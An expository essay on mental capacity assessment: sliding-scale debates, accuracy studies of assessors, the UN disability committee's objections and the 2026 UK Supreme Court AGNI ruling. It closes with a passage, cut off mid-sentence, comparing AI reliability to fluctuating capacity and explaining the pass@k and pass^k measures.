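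The signs should therefore prompt an assessment, not replace it. Some patients will miss early treatment, because those who still have capacity can refuse it and get worse. This loss may be smaller than both critics and supporters expect if other patients are like Jessica. At the first signs of relapse, when she was most likely to have capacity, she still agreed with her plan and was willing to work out her treatment with the staff.

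## Should riskier decisions demand more capacity?

Early in a relapse, a patient's capacity may be in doubt just when a great deal depends on her decision. Some philosophers think she should need more ability to make that decision than to choose her lunch. The philosopher James Drane proposed a scale for this in 1985. Under his scale, a patient accepting a safe treatment that plainly helps only has to be aware of what is happening and agree to it. If she wants to do something very dangerous that most people would think irrational, she has to appreciate what it would mean for her and give reasons. Choices between these extremes require ordinary understanding.

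Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argued that any test of capacity already balances letting people run their own lives against protecting them from harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a society that cared only about free choice would honour whatever a person managed to say, without assessing capacity at all. Buchanan and Brock thought the balance should shift towards protection when a choice poses a much greater threat to the patient's welfare. On this sliding scale, the more harmful a choice looks, the more ability the patient needs to make it.

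Dangerous decisions may seem to need more ability only because they are often complicated, but a decision can be dangerous without being complicated, or the reverse. Refusing a blood transfusion, for example, can be fatal but is easy to understand, while choosing a mobile-phone tariff is confusing but almost harmless. A functional test already requires more ability for complicated decisions, because they involve more relevant information. The sliding scale also requires more ability for dangerous decisions, even when they are no more complicated.

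### Able to say yes but not no

Suppose doctors find a small tumour in Ruth's bowel. A safe operation would remove it, and without surgery she will probably die. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, her ability to decide about the surgery is 60. She needs a score of 40 to accept the operation, because accepting is safe, and 80 to refuse it, because refusing is dangerous. Ruth therefore has capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it.

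Buchanan and Brock recognized and accepted this consequence of their view. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that a test of ability should assess how a person decides, not what she chooses. Ruth's mind is the same whichever answer she gives, yet her answer determines whether she has capacity. Her answer also makes little difference to whether the surgeon operates. If she agrees, he acts on her consent, and if she refuses, he finds her incapable and will probably operate in her best interests.

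Wicclair also thought that the sliding scale made the promise to respect every capable patient's choice meaningless, because doctors would already have considered the risk when deciding who was capable. He warned too that if the standard for agreeing to treatment is very low, doctors may accept consent from people who cannot decide at all.

Brock replied that accepting and refusing are separate choices, which a patient reaches by different reasoning. This is unconvincing because Ruth needs the same information whether she accepts or refuses. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, quotes the philosopher Neil Manson's point that a rational decision about a course of action requires understanding both the action and the consequences of doing nothing.

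Another defender of the sliding scale, Ian Wilks, compared the patient to a moderately skilled acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Pugh answers that staying on the rope is part of being good at tightrope walking, whereas a person can be good at making her own decisions and still choose something dangerous. A cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is no less skilled when a place at chef school depends on the result. The school might reasonably want someone more reliable, but its reason would be the consequences of failure.

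A better reply is that whether a patient accepts or refuses treatment affects only when an assessment should begin. Doctors usually recommend treatments that help, so a refusal gives them more reason to check capacity. Den Hartogh (2015) accepts this in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* but insists that the result of the check must apply to both answers. If Ruth cannot choose between having the operation and going without it, neither her consent nor her refusal is valid, and someone else must decide. English courts also ask whether a patient can make the decision about treatment, rather than testing consent and refusal separately.

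Den Hartogh points out that danger could still raise the capacity required for the whole choice. Ruth would then need 80 to decide about the operation at all. This removes the odd asymmetry, but Wicclair's underlying objection remains, since Ruth would still lose the decision because of the danger and not because her abilities had changed.

Defenders also deny that the sliding scale is especially paternalistic. Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, compare it with a fixed bar set midway between the low and high ones. Assessors using the sliding scale wrongly fail fewer capable people overall, because minor decisions, which have the lower bar, are much more common than serious ones. Suppose capable people make 900 minor choices and 100 serious ones. If assessors using a fixed bar wrongly fail them on 5 per cent of all choices, they lose 50 choices.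 If assessors using a sliding scale wrongly fail them on 1 per cent of the minor choices and 20 per cent of the serious ones, they lose 29.

However, 20 of those 29 are serious, compared with 5 of the 50. People mind losing a decision about surgery much more than one about painkillers. The saving on minor choices is also smaller than it looks, because the law presumes capacity and nobody assesses capacity for most of them.

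### More ability or more certainty?

"Riskier decisions demand more capacity" can mean that Ruth needs greater ability to refuse the operation than to refuse a painkiller. It can also mean that she needs the same ability for both, but her doctors should be surer she has it before they let her refuse the operation. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the question. Twenty-two supported requiring greater ability as risk rises, 12 supported requiring only greater certainty, and 7 supported neither. None of the critics objected to requiring greater certainty.

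Wilks doubted that requiring more certainty about a patient's ability really differs from requiring more ability. He argued that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard. But as Pugh points out, a student who passes an easy exam without learning the material still hasn't learned it. The two requirements also give different answers when there is no uncertainty. Suppose Ruth's doctors know that her ability is exactly 60 and that the ordinary standard is 50. If serious decisions require only more certainty that she meets that standard, she may refuse the operation, because her doctors are already certain. If serious decisions require an ability of 80, she may not refuse it.

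A simple rule shows how much certainty to demand. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is capable, *b* the value of respecting a capable choice, and *c* the harm of honouring an incapable one. Honouring her choice gains *b* with probability *p* and costs *c* with probability 1 − *p*. Compared with overriding it, honouring it is therefore worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is above zero when

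*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If *b* is 1, the threshold is 0.5 when *c* is 1 and 0.9 when *c* is 9. A patient who is 80 per cent likely to be capable could choose between two similar antibiotics, but could not refuse an operation that would save her life. If she accepts the operation, *c* is close to zero, because the treatment is good for her even if she is incapable. Her doctors can then act on her consent at almost any value of *p*. They can treat consent and refusal differently without claiming that her ability changes with her answer.

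Her answer may nevertheless be evidence about her ability. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients like Ruth are capable, and 8 of those 80 refuse the operation, as do 8 of the other 20. Only half of the 16 patients who refuse are capable, so a refusal lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.5. English law forbids a finding of incapacity merely because a choice is unwise, but it doesn't forbid taking the choice into account. However, a doctor who is confident in his own advice may underestimate how often capable patients reject it.

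Under this rule, a more serious decision doesn't always need more certainty. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argued for a stricter test for refusals because wrongly honouring a refusal does more harm than wrongly honouring consent. Pugh objects that operating on a capable person against her will is also a serious wrong, and that this wrong may grow with the stakes too. If *b* rises to 9 along with *c*, the threshold falls back to 0.5. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may well be in this position, because the decision that could kill her is also central to her faith.

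Pugh would require better evidence of capacity for riskier decisions, but not a higher level of capacity. Raising the required level means that fewer patients are wrongly judged to have capacity but more are wrongly judged to lack it, whereas a more thorough assessment can reduce both mistakes. For a confused man who no longer wants to return to his care home, this might mean consulting an old-age psychiatrist and asking his daughter what he used to say about the home. Such inquiries take time and can distress patients or damage their trust in their own judgement, so they are worth making only when the stakes are high enough.

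The rule supports Pugh's advice. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *b* is 1 and *c* is 9. Without further evidence, the doctors should override the patient's choice, and overriding counts as zero. If they could find out for certain whether she was capable, they would honour her choice in 80 per cent of cases, for an average gain of 0.8. For a trivial choice, with *b* and *c* both at 0.1, they should honour it even without further evidence, and certainty would add only 0.02. But no real assessment provides certainty, and sometimes the surgeon cannot wait, so the doctors still have to decide what value of *p* is enough.

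Pugh also holds that respect for a person's own choices takes priority over her welfare. If that priority were absolute, *b* would be far larger than *c* and the threshold would be close to zero, so doctors would have to honour choices by people who almost certainly lacked capacity. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to accept some trade-off between respecting choices and protecting welfare.

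### Costs missing from the rule

Being overruled can humiliate a person even if she lacks capacity. Den Hartogh gives the example of a woman with dementia whose carers won't let her cook her own meals or spend her own money. They may be able to justify this to others, but not to her. The rule leaves out the harm of overriding an incapable choice. If that harm is *d*, it offsets part of *c*, and the threshold becomes (*c* − *d*)/(*b* + *c* − *d*). With *b* at 1, *c* at 9 and *d* at 4, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.83. The harm also depends on what the carers do, since locking someone in a hospital is a much greater intrusion than making her wear a helmet.

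The rule also assumes a single, final choice between honouring and overriding a patient's decision. Ruth may be able to refuse the operation this week and change her mind next week without much added danger, so her doctors can respect the refusal and ask again. They can't do that if refusing will kill her by tonight. But a forced amputation can't be undone either, so irreversibility is not always a reason to override.

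Somebody also has to choose the numbers. A doctor who recommended the operation will tend to set *c* high, and a patient who dreads surgery would set *b* high. In Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues' *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, one participant admitted that they found patients capable more readily than many colleagues did, perhaps because they valued autonomy more. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but writing down *b* and *c* would at least reveal it. The patient's values should count heavily in setting *b*, since the decision will shape her life.

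### What do judges and doctors do?

The English Court of Appeal stated the sliding scale plainly in *Re T*, a 1992 case about a young woman who had refused a blood transfusion. It asked whether a patient's capacity was "commensurate with the gravity of the decision" and added, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The natural reading is that more serious decisions require greater ability, not just stronger evidence of it.

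The Mental Capacity Act 2005 contains no such scale. It requires proof that the person probably lacks capacity, however much is at stake. In terms of the rule, a court honours the choice unless *p* falls below 0.5, as if *b* and *c* were always equal. Danger still matters as part of the relevant information, and a judge may want fuller evidence when the person's life depends on the choice. This is close to Pugh's position and fits the Act better than the wording of *Re T* does.

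Doctors seem to respond to risk when they assess capacity. In 2006 Scott Kim, who later defended the sliding scale with Berens, published an experimental video survey with three colleagues. They concluded that clinicians experienced in assessing capacity were "clearly influenced" by the risks and benefits of the patient's decision. This could mean that the clinicians required more ability for riskier decisions, or that they required the same ability but wanted to be surer the patient had it.

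Kane and colleagues interviewed 26 senior psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand, who described 73 difficult cases. Several said they raised the threshold for capacity as the risk rose, while others wanted more evidence that the patient was capable. Some worried that a patient with cognitive impairment who made a risky choice would in effect have to prove her capacity, although the law presumes it. The psychiatrists broadly agreed that greater risk called for a more intensive assessment and more effort to support the patient. Because the researchers had asked for difficult cases, the interviews can't show how often doctors raise the threshold in ordinary ones.

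An estimate of risk can affect whether someone is found to have capacity. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Staff had also become more flexible about her mealtimes, but the psychiatrist thought the lower estimate of risk had affected the result. The lower estimate may also have made her own view of the danger look more reasonable.

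### Asking when to override a choice

Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, think doctors should stop presenting judgements about risk as findings about capacity. They imagine two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who are forty, somewhat paranoid and recovering from blood poisoning caused by an infected toe. Both refuse to have the toe amputated, partly because paranoia makes them distrust the medical team. They have identical abilities and face equally complicated choices. Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another bout of blood poisoning would almost certainly kill him, whereas Gretel's doctors could treat another bout.

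Fogal and Schwan believe that doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. A fixed threshold cannot produce that result, because either both patients meet it or neither does. Demanding more certainty about their capacity doesn't help either if everyone knows exactly how able they are. The sliding scale produces the result by declaring that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. But Hansel governs his own choice just as well as Gretel governs hers. The doctors overrule him because he might die, and the finding of incapacity conceals that reason.

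A sliding scale, which demands more capacity for riskier decisions, makes doctors' reasoning circular. Doctors are supposed to let a patient decide because she has capacity. On the sliding scale, they weigh her abilities against the danger before finding that she has it, so the finding only repeats their conclusion about who should decide.

Fogal and Schwan reject the possible defence that Hansel's choice is not autonomous enough to deserve respect, because Gretel's would then deserve none either, leaving no reason to let her refuse an operation that would be good for her. They would instead measure the degree to which a choice is the patient's own and weigh that openly against the patient's welfare and values, the harm of forced treatment, and fairness. Above a certain level, which most adults would reach, the patient's choice would always stand. Den Hartogh had reached a similar conclusion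 in 2015, proposing that doctors stop sorting patients into competent and incompetent and directly discuss patients' authority to decide.

Fogal and Schwan describe the sliding scale correctly, but their remedy would give doctors a new power to openly overrule fairly able patients for their own good. An English doctor who finds that Hansel meets the ordinary standard must accept his refusal, and Fogal and Schwan say little about how the law would have to change. Den Hartogh concedes that people often misjudge what is good for someone else, and that this is the strongest argument for letting the law consider ability alone. Doctors who had the new power might use it too often.

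Doctors could adopt the more open reasoning without the new power by recording the patient's abilities and the danger of her choice separately, and counting only the abilities towards a finding of incapacity. This might have helped C, the Broadmoor patient, because someone could have noticed that his psychiatrist's estimate of the danger was out of date.

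## Are capacity assessments accurate, and are they fair?

A separate record of a patient's abilities helps only if it is accurate, which is hard to check because no scan or blood test shows whether Ruth can weigh information. Researchers have had to check accuracy indirectly, by giving patients and healthy people the same interview or by asking several assessors to judge the same patient.

### Patients and healthy people

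The best-known comparison is the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, which Grisso and Appelbaum published in 1995. They interviewed American patients recently hospitalized with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease, and matched each group with people from the community of similar age, sex, race and social class. About 500 people took part. One test measured whether participants understood information about a treatment, and another whether they could reason about their options. A third test, of appreciation, measured whether patients accepted that they were ill and that treatment might help. The community group did not take it because they had no illness to accept.

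On each test, roughly a quarter of the patients with schizophrenia scored in the range the researchers called impaired. Different patients tended to fail different tests, so 52 per cent failed at least one. The figure was 24 per cent for patients with depression, 12 per cent for those with heart disease and 4 per cent for the healthy people.

This is strong evidence against a status test. A hospital that treated schizophrenia as proof of incapacity would have been wrong about nearly half of these patients on the strictest scoring, and about three quarters if it considered only one of the abilities. It would also have missed the few healthy people who did badly. But the 52 per cent figure can't be read as the share of patients who lacked capacity in law, because the researchers based their cut-offs on the spread of scores rather than on what a court would require, and they tested people soon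 after admission, when many were at their worst.

Later reviews estimate that between a quarter and a half of patients lack capacity. Okai and colleagues (2007), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, found 37 papers that used 29 assessment tools. In the median study, 29 per cent of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015) pooled 58 studies and found that 45 per cent of psychiatric patients and 34 per cent of medical patients lacked capacity, with overlapping margins of error. Calcedo-Barba and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier reviews and again concluded that most people with severe mental disorders can make decisions about their healthcare. The exact percentages mean little because the studies used so many tools and definitions. The similarity between medical and psychiatric wards is more interesting, because doctors worry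 about capacity much more on psychiatric wards.

Raymont and colleagues (2004) studied 302 people admitted to medical wards in a London hospital, 72 of whom were unconscious, severely confused or unable to express a choice. The researchers interviewed 159 of the others and judged that 31 per cent of those interviewed lacked capacity. The teams treating these patients had rarely noticed, probably because doctors have no reason to test a confused patient who agrees with them. Okai and colleagues found that refusing treatment was one of the strongest predictors of incapacity, which may partly reflect assessors' distrust of refusals.

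### Five doctors and the same recordings

Marson and colleagues (1997) asked five doctors experienced in assessing capacity to watch recorded capacity interviews and judge whether each person could consent to treatment. Sixteen of the people were healthy and 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease. The doctors agreed 98 per cent of the time about the healthy people but only 56 per cent of the time about the patients. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0 when assessors agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.14 for the patients.

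Every doctor saw the same recording, so fluctuations in a patient's capacity could not explain the disagreement. If each patient either had capacity or lacked it, one doctor was wrong whenever two disagreed. The doctors disagreed in 44 per cent of comparisons, so on average they were wrong at least 22 per cent of the time.

Doctors agreed more when they had clearer instructions. In a follow-up in 2000, Marson and colleagues asked five doctors to apply specific legal standards before giving their own verdict, and agreement rose to 76 per cent, with a kappa of 0.48. Cairns and colleagues (2005) found even higher agreement in a study of 55 psychiatric inpatients in London. Two interviewers saw each patient separately, one to seven days apart, and used Grisso and Appelbaum's structured interview. Their yes-or-no verdicts had a kappa of 0.82. Senior clinicians who read transcripts of the same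 interviews had an average kappa of 0.84.

The structured interview probably doesn't explain all of the contrast with 1997. Many psychiatric inpatients are plainly very ill and many others are nearly well, whereas people with mild dementia are harder to tell apart. Still, asking every patient the same questions removes one obvious reason for assessors to differ, and it takes little extra effort.

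Assessors can agree and still be wrong, because their agreement can come from shared training, shared notes or a shared dislike of what the patient has chosen. If a colleague had relied on the same out-of-date forecast as C's psychiatrist at Broadmoor, the two might have agreed perfectly and both been wrong. Disagreement, as with the recordings, does prove that at least one assessor is wrong.

When capacity fluctuates, disagreement between assessors is weaker evidence that their assessments are unreliable. If one assessor sees Ruth in the morning and another sees her at night, they may reach opposite verdicts and both be right, but a study that compared the verdicts would count the assessments as unreliable. The high kappa in London suggests that most of those patients stayed much the same for up to a week, but we can learn little from it about people like Ruth, who change within a day.

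Time of day affects the abilities on which capacity depends. In *Sharper in the morning* (Wilks, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2021), older adults took short tests on their phones several times a day for a week, and they scored lower on a memory test in the evening. The test measured memory, not capacity, and a small drop matters only to someone close to failing. Teaching can have a larger effect. Carpenter, Gold and colleagues (2000) tested whether 30 people with schizophrenia could decide about joining a research study. These participants scored worse than 24 healthy people. The researchers then explained the study again to those who had done badly, who did about as well as the healthy group on a second test. An assessor who had stopped after the first test would have recorded an incapacity that an explanation could remove, which is a good reason for the Act to require practical help.

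### A line across a slope

Some of the disagreement arises because the law requires a yes-or-no answer. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, in *Risk and Capacity*, point out that people can understand, retain and weigh information to a greater or lesser degree. Under the Act, however, a person either has or lacks capacity for a decision, with "no grey area". An assessor therefore has to find the point on a continuous scale of understanding below which somebody else makes the decision.

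Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 50. Ruth scores 51 and may make her own decision, while her neighbour, who scores 49, may not, although no one who talked to them both could tell their abilities apart. This is the cliff-edge problem, and measurement error makes it worse. If assessors' scores scatter around a person's true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points, someone whose true ability is 60 will fail about 2 per cent of the time, but someone at 52 will fail about 34 per cent of the time. Two independent assessors would agree about that second person only 55 per cent of the time. Marson's doctors agreed about patients with mild Alzheimer's disease almost exactly that often, and many of those patients were plausibly near the pass mark.

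The sliding scale changes the pass mark for risky decisions, but a person can still fall just short of it. A more promising answer is to reduce how much control they lose when they do. Judges do this when they give extra weight to the views of someone who nearly has capacity, as Hedley told PWK's carers to do. Ruth's neighbour would then usually get what he wants, although he would need someone's permission. Limited guardianship also helps, because failing an assessment on one matter doesn't take away a person's right to decide others.

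Some decisions have to be yes or no. A court must declare a will valid or void, and a surgeon must either amputate a foot or leave it. But the law can still consider a patient's opinion about an operation after finding that the patient lacks the capacity to decide.

### The objection from the United Nations

More accurate tests would not satisfy the CRPD Committee. Its *General Comment No. 1* (2014) interprets Article 12 of the UN disability convention, which says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee thinks functional tests discriminate because assessors apply them mostly to disabled people. It also objects that assessors claim to know how a person's mind works, and that a person who fails the test loses her right to equal recognition before the law. Everyone's decision-making skills vary, and the committee thinks a lack of skill never justifies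 removing legal capacity.

The complaint about discrimination has some force, since the English Act leaves people with no impairment free to make bad decisions. It is also hard to get out of the system once in it. *Unlawful deprivation of liberty and the retrospective effect of AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports that in hearings the group's volunteers watched, when people argued that they had capacity, judges almost always decided that they didn't. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong, since the cases that get argued may be weak ones, but it gives people little reason to expect success.

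The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group that studied the English Act in 2014, agreed with critics that requiring an impairment was discriminatory and that the best-interests standard gave too little protection to people's own wishes. But it did not accept that the convention requires states to abolish all decisions made on another person's behalf. Even in Ireland, where the test doesn't require an impairment, assessors will still mostly test disabled people, because doubts about capacity usually arise when someone is ill or impaired. A rule that affects one group more than another can be fair if it has a good enough purpose and goes no further than it needs to, so the fairness of the tests depends on whether they protect people well enough to justify what they take away.

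The committee wants to replace the tests with support. A person might choose trusted friends to help her decide, receive information in a form she can use, or plan ahead for a crisis. She could refuse the support, and it could not depend on an assessment of her mental capacity. If it isn't practicable to find out what she wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on what they consider best for her. The committee also wants safeguards against supporters who pressure the person they are helping. It says states must replace substitute decision-making altogether, rather than just add support to the existing system.

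This would work well for much of Ruth's life. Her sister could explain the care home's brochure, and Ruth could decide. The portfolio is harder because Ruth would keep the legal power to sell her shares, but a supporter could explain them patiently and, like her broker, still fail to make her understand. If she then told the supporter to sell everything and give the money to the roofer at the door, he would have to either help her or find a reason to refuse. Freeman and colleagues (2015), a group of mental health specialists, argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's approach could undermine disabled people's other rights, including their rights to health and to life.

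Sometimes nobody can discover a person's will, as when an unconscious man arrives at hospital with no papers and no family. The committee's answer is to interpret whatever evidence there is, but with no evidence the doctors will do what most patients would want, which is roughly what a best-interests standard would require. When Peru abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, it still had to let judges appoint supporters for people who cannot express their will in any way. Someone must decide whether a person falls into that group, and that decision looks much like a finding that she can't communicate a choice.

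A conflict within one person's will is more troublesome. Doctors instructed to respect Jessica's will and preferences wouldn't know whether to follow her written request for admission or her protests when she was manic. In *World Psychiatry* in 2019, the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed using "will" for a person's deeper and more lasting commitments and "preferences" for what she wants at the moment. If the two conflict, he would sometimes let doctors override the preference to give effect to the will, whether the patient has a mental illness, a head injury or no diagnosis.

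Szmukler's proposal suits Jessica, who had written her commitments down. It helps less with someone whose values have always been unsettled, or with Ruth if her dementia slowly changes what she cares about. It also brings back an assessment, because a doctor has to judge whether what a patient says now expresses her will. This would be a kind of functional test, though it would measure her choice against her own values, not the doctor's. The committee is right that support should come first and that people shouldn't lose their say because they fail a test, but it has not shown how to avoid judging who is able to decide.

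### Consent without capacity

In June 2026, in a case about confinement, the UK Supreme Court gave legal effect to the wishes of people who fail the functional test, but many disability campaigners were appalled. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, nobody may be deprived of liberty without a lawful procedure and a speedy route to a court. A person who validly consents to confinement is not deprived of liberty, so it matters whether someone who lacks capacity to decide about her care can consent.

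In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court considered three disabled adults who lived under close supervision in ordinary-looking homes. The majority held that such people are deprived of liberty if they are under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave", which lawyers called the acid test. It made no difference that a person was content or that the home was pleasant because, in Lady Hale's words, "a gilded cage is still a cage". For twelve years, professionals also understood the decision to mean that anyone who lacked capacity could not consent to such an arrangement.

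Walker (2026) explains in *Rule of law* that people deprived of their liberty in a care home or hospital had safeguards, including two independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge the arrangement in court. England had 13,000 such cases in 2013–14 and about ten times as many the following year. By 2024–25 there were 364,900 applications, and local authorities could not keep up.

Northern Ireland's Minister of Health wanted to issue guidance saying that people without capacity could consent to their care arrangements through their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether that would breach Article 5. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) (AGNI), seven judges unanimously held that it would not, and overruled *Cheshire West*.

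Their main reason was that the European Court of Human Rights had never used an acid test. That court looks at a person's whole situation, including the type of restriction, how long it lasts, how carers carry it out and how it affects her. The Supreme Court therefore thought that *Cheshire West* had wrongly excluded relevant facts. A normal home, a protective purpose and the absence of any objection from someone able to object all count against finding a deprivation of liberty. If a person cannot leave because of her physical condition, it may be that nobody is confining her. In doubtful cases, judges can compare her situation with that of a prisoner in a cell.

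The court also separated consent from capacity. "Valid consent" comes from the European cases and has a different meaning from consent in English medical law. A person who can't weigh the relevant information about where to live may still know where she is, have a basic understanding of her circumstances, and be able to tell people whether she is happy there. If so, her acceptance can count as valid consent and her refusal as a refusal. If there is "serious doubt" about her attitude, nobody should infer that she consents. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces the passage where the judges acknowledged how hard it can be to tell whether a disabled person is agreeing to restrictions or objecting to them.

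This seems to be only a partial answer to the cliff edge. A person's opinion still has legal force after she fails the test for capacity, but that force is uneven and doesn't give her the decision. If Ruth lacked capacity to decide about the care home and seemed content there, her contentment could help to remove the independent checks on her placement. If she hated it, her objection would help to bring them back, but it wouldn't entitle her to leave.

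Three charities that took part in the case, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, said the ruling "sets us back decades". In Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’*, they say that many people will lose independent inspections, advocates and automatic legal aid, which will make abuse easier to hide. The charities fear that officials will mistake passivity for consent, even when a person is sedated or has never known a freer life. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told Walker that a person might also seem content because she depends on her carers and fears them.

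Part of the statement overstates the law. The judges said that mere compliance may not be enough for valid consent, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) tells staff to ask how they know what a person wants and to watch for sedation, fear and pressure. The larger worry remains despite these warnings, because carers who run a bad home are the least likely to report that a resident is unhappy. The old rule sent in an outsider without waiting for such a report.

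Defenders of the ruling reply that other protections remain. Carers must still act in a person's best interests, councils have duties towards people who need care, and Article 8 of the Convention protects private life. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources*, whose author was one of the Attorney General's barristers, notes that the Supreme Court relied heavily on these protections. It suggests that critics hold the authorities to what they in effect promised. That is good advice, but most of these protections work only if somebody complains. The old system also failed many people, since a safeguard that applies to hundreds of thousands may reach them late or not at all. Fewer cases could mean better checks for the people who most need them, if officials choose the right cases.

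### The first cases

In the Court of Protection case *Oxfordshire County Council v P* (2026), Judge Owens considered a woman in her twenties with a learning disability who lived in supported housing. The outer doors were locked, her bedroom door had sensors, and she could go out only with a member of staff. Nobody restrained or sedated her. She had said at various times that she wanted to live with her grandmother, her parents and her advocate, and it was unclear what she understood by "home". Owens did not infer consent from these confused wishes, and treated her as deprived of her liberty.

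Mustafa, who was nearly sixteen, lived in a residential school. His guardian raised 48 incidents from the past year, and staff had physically restrained him in many of them. The High Court held that he was not deprived of his liberty. According to Hill Dickinson's *Post- 'AGNI' deprivation of liberty decisions* (2026), the judge noted that Mustafa was generally happy there, and thought that staff could rely on other legal powers if he withdrew his consent while they were holding him. The law firm observes that the young woman whom nobody restrained was deprived of her liberty, while Mustafa, whom staff did restrain, was not. Their circumstances differed in other ways, but a care-home manager who read both judgments might struggle to predict how a court would decide the next case.

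AR's case bears out some of the charities' fears. He was twenty-five, with autism and a moderate to severe learning disability, and staff controlled his movements and restrained him when necessary. Extracts in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* show that Judge Burrows, who had been a junior barrister in *Cheshire West*, held that AR was not confined in the sense that Article 5 requires. He relied on the protective purpose of the restrictions, the fairly normal setting and AR's activities outside it. He didn't need to consider consent, but he found that AR could not have given it. AR could show whether he was happy, but there was little evidence that he understood the restrictions or the possibility of living elsewhere.

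AR therefore lost the protection of Article 5 without consenting. The charities had concentrated on false findings of consent, but a judge who finds that someone isn't confined doesn't have to decide whether he consents. Burrows was uneasy that people like AR would lose reviews and advocates. He saw no need to order a review for AR because the council had agreed to pay for an advocate for a year, but other councils may not agree to do so. The case is now going directly to the Court of Appeal, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy.

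Clear objections have mattered most. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) quotes Judge Hilder's remark that a woman known as BW was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". Hilder considered her "the very exemplar" of a person whom the state must safeguard. The same group's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026) describes another case that depended on objections, but its observer complains that judges often don't explain how they reach these decisions.

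*Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes the case of AB, a pregnant seventeen-year-old with a severe learning disability whose doctors planned to sedate her for a caesarean. AB barely understood the plan and could not object to it in advance. The judge, Victoria Butler-Cole, said that AB expressed preferences by reacting to what was happening, not by discussing it beforehand, and would conclude only that AB had not objected so far. Sedating AB because she strongly opposed the operation might well have deprived her of her liberty, but the doctors planned to sedate her to keep her calm in a strange place.

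Another case shows how easily an assessor can misread someone. TW repeatedly objected to living in her care home, but she complained mostly to people from outside, so she might have seemed content if the only evidence had come from the staff she saw every day. A very experienced assessor who had been unable to engage with her concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) reports that after TW's social worker gave the court a fuller picture, the council stopped defending the assessor's conclusion and became neutral.

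Contentment can also fluctuate. Burrows asked what should happen when a person's position changes from time to time, and who should decide. He advised erring on the side of caution. Under government guidance, staff should likewise refer anyone who moves between seeming content and seeming to object. This rule is sensible for now, but it raises the same problem that courts had with PG and AW. If Ruth is cheerful in the care home all morning but tries the locked door every evening, a visitor who comes at eleven in the morning will report that she is happy. Someone also needs to be there at nine at night to record what she does.

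## How uneven is the reliability of AI systems?

A visitor who stays all day will learn that Ruth's bad hours come in the evening. People who rely on AI systems have more trouble predicting failures, because a system can do a task well and then fail at it a minute later without any visible change. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models respond to a written request, called a prompt.

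The reliability of AI systems varies in four ways. A model may be good at one task and bad at another, such as writing a working program but miscounting the mugs in a photograph. It may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. It may give different answers to the same prompt, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Its maker may also replace it with a new version that has different strengths.

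This variation between tasks resembles decision-specific capacity, since Ruth can also manage some matters and not others. But researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and most benchmarks record only whether the model got the right result. That makes them outcome tests rather than functional tests, in the Law Commission's terms. This is less of a problem when everyone can agree on the right answer, such as the number of mugs.

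Variation between attempts resembles fluctuating capacity, but more loosely. Ruth's confusion comes from her illness and lasts for hours. A model's failure may last for a single attempt, and the next attempt can succeed seconds later, so there is no point in waiting until morning to try again. But it is easy to ask a model the same question sixteen times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with Ruth.

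The other two kinds of variation have no close counterpart in capacity law. An assessor rewords a question to help Ruth understand it, but a model can fail after an edit that makes the question no harder. Dementia usually changes a person over months or years, whereas a company can replace a model overnight. Tests of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

### Once or every time

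Researchers use two measures to separate what a model can do from what it does consistently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k is more useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k matters more when every attempt takes effect, as when a system pays bills.

Suppose a model attempts a task six times and gets it right five times. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83 per cent. For the other figures, imagine drawing four of the six attempts at random without putting any back. There are 15 possible sets of four. Only one attempt failed, so every set contains a success and pass@4 is 100 per cent. Ten of the sets include the failure, and in the other 5 all four attempts succeeded, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 per cent. In general, if *c* of *n* attempts are correct,

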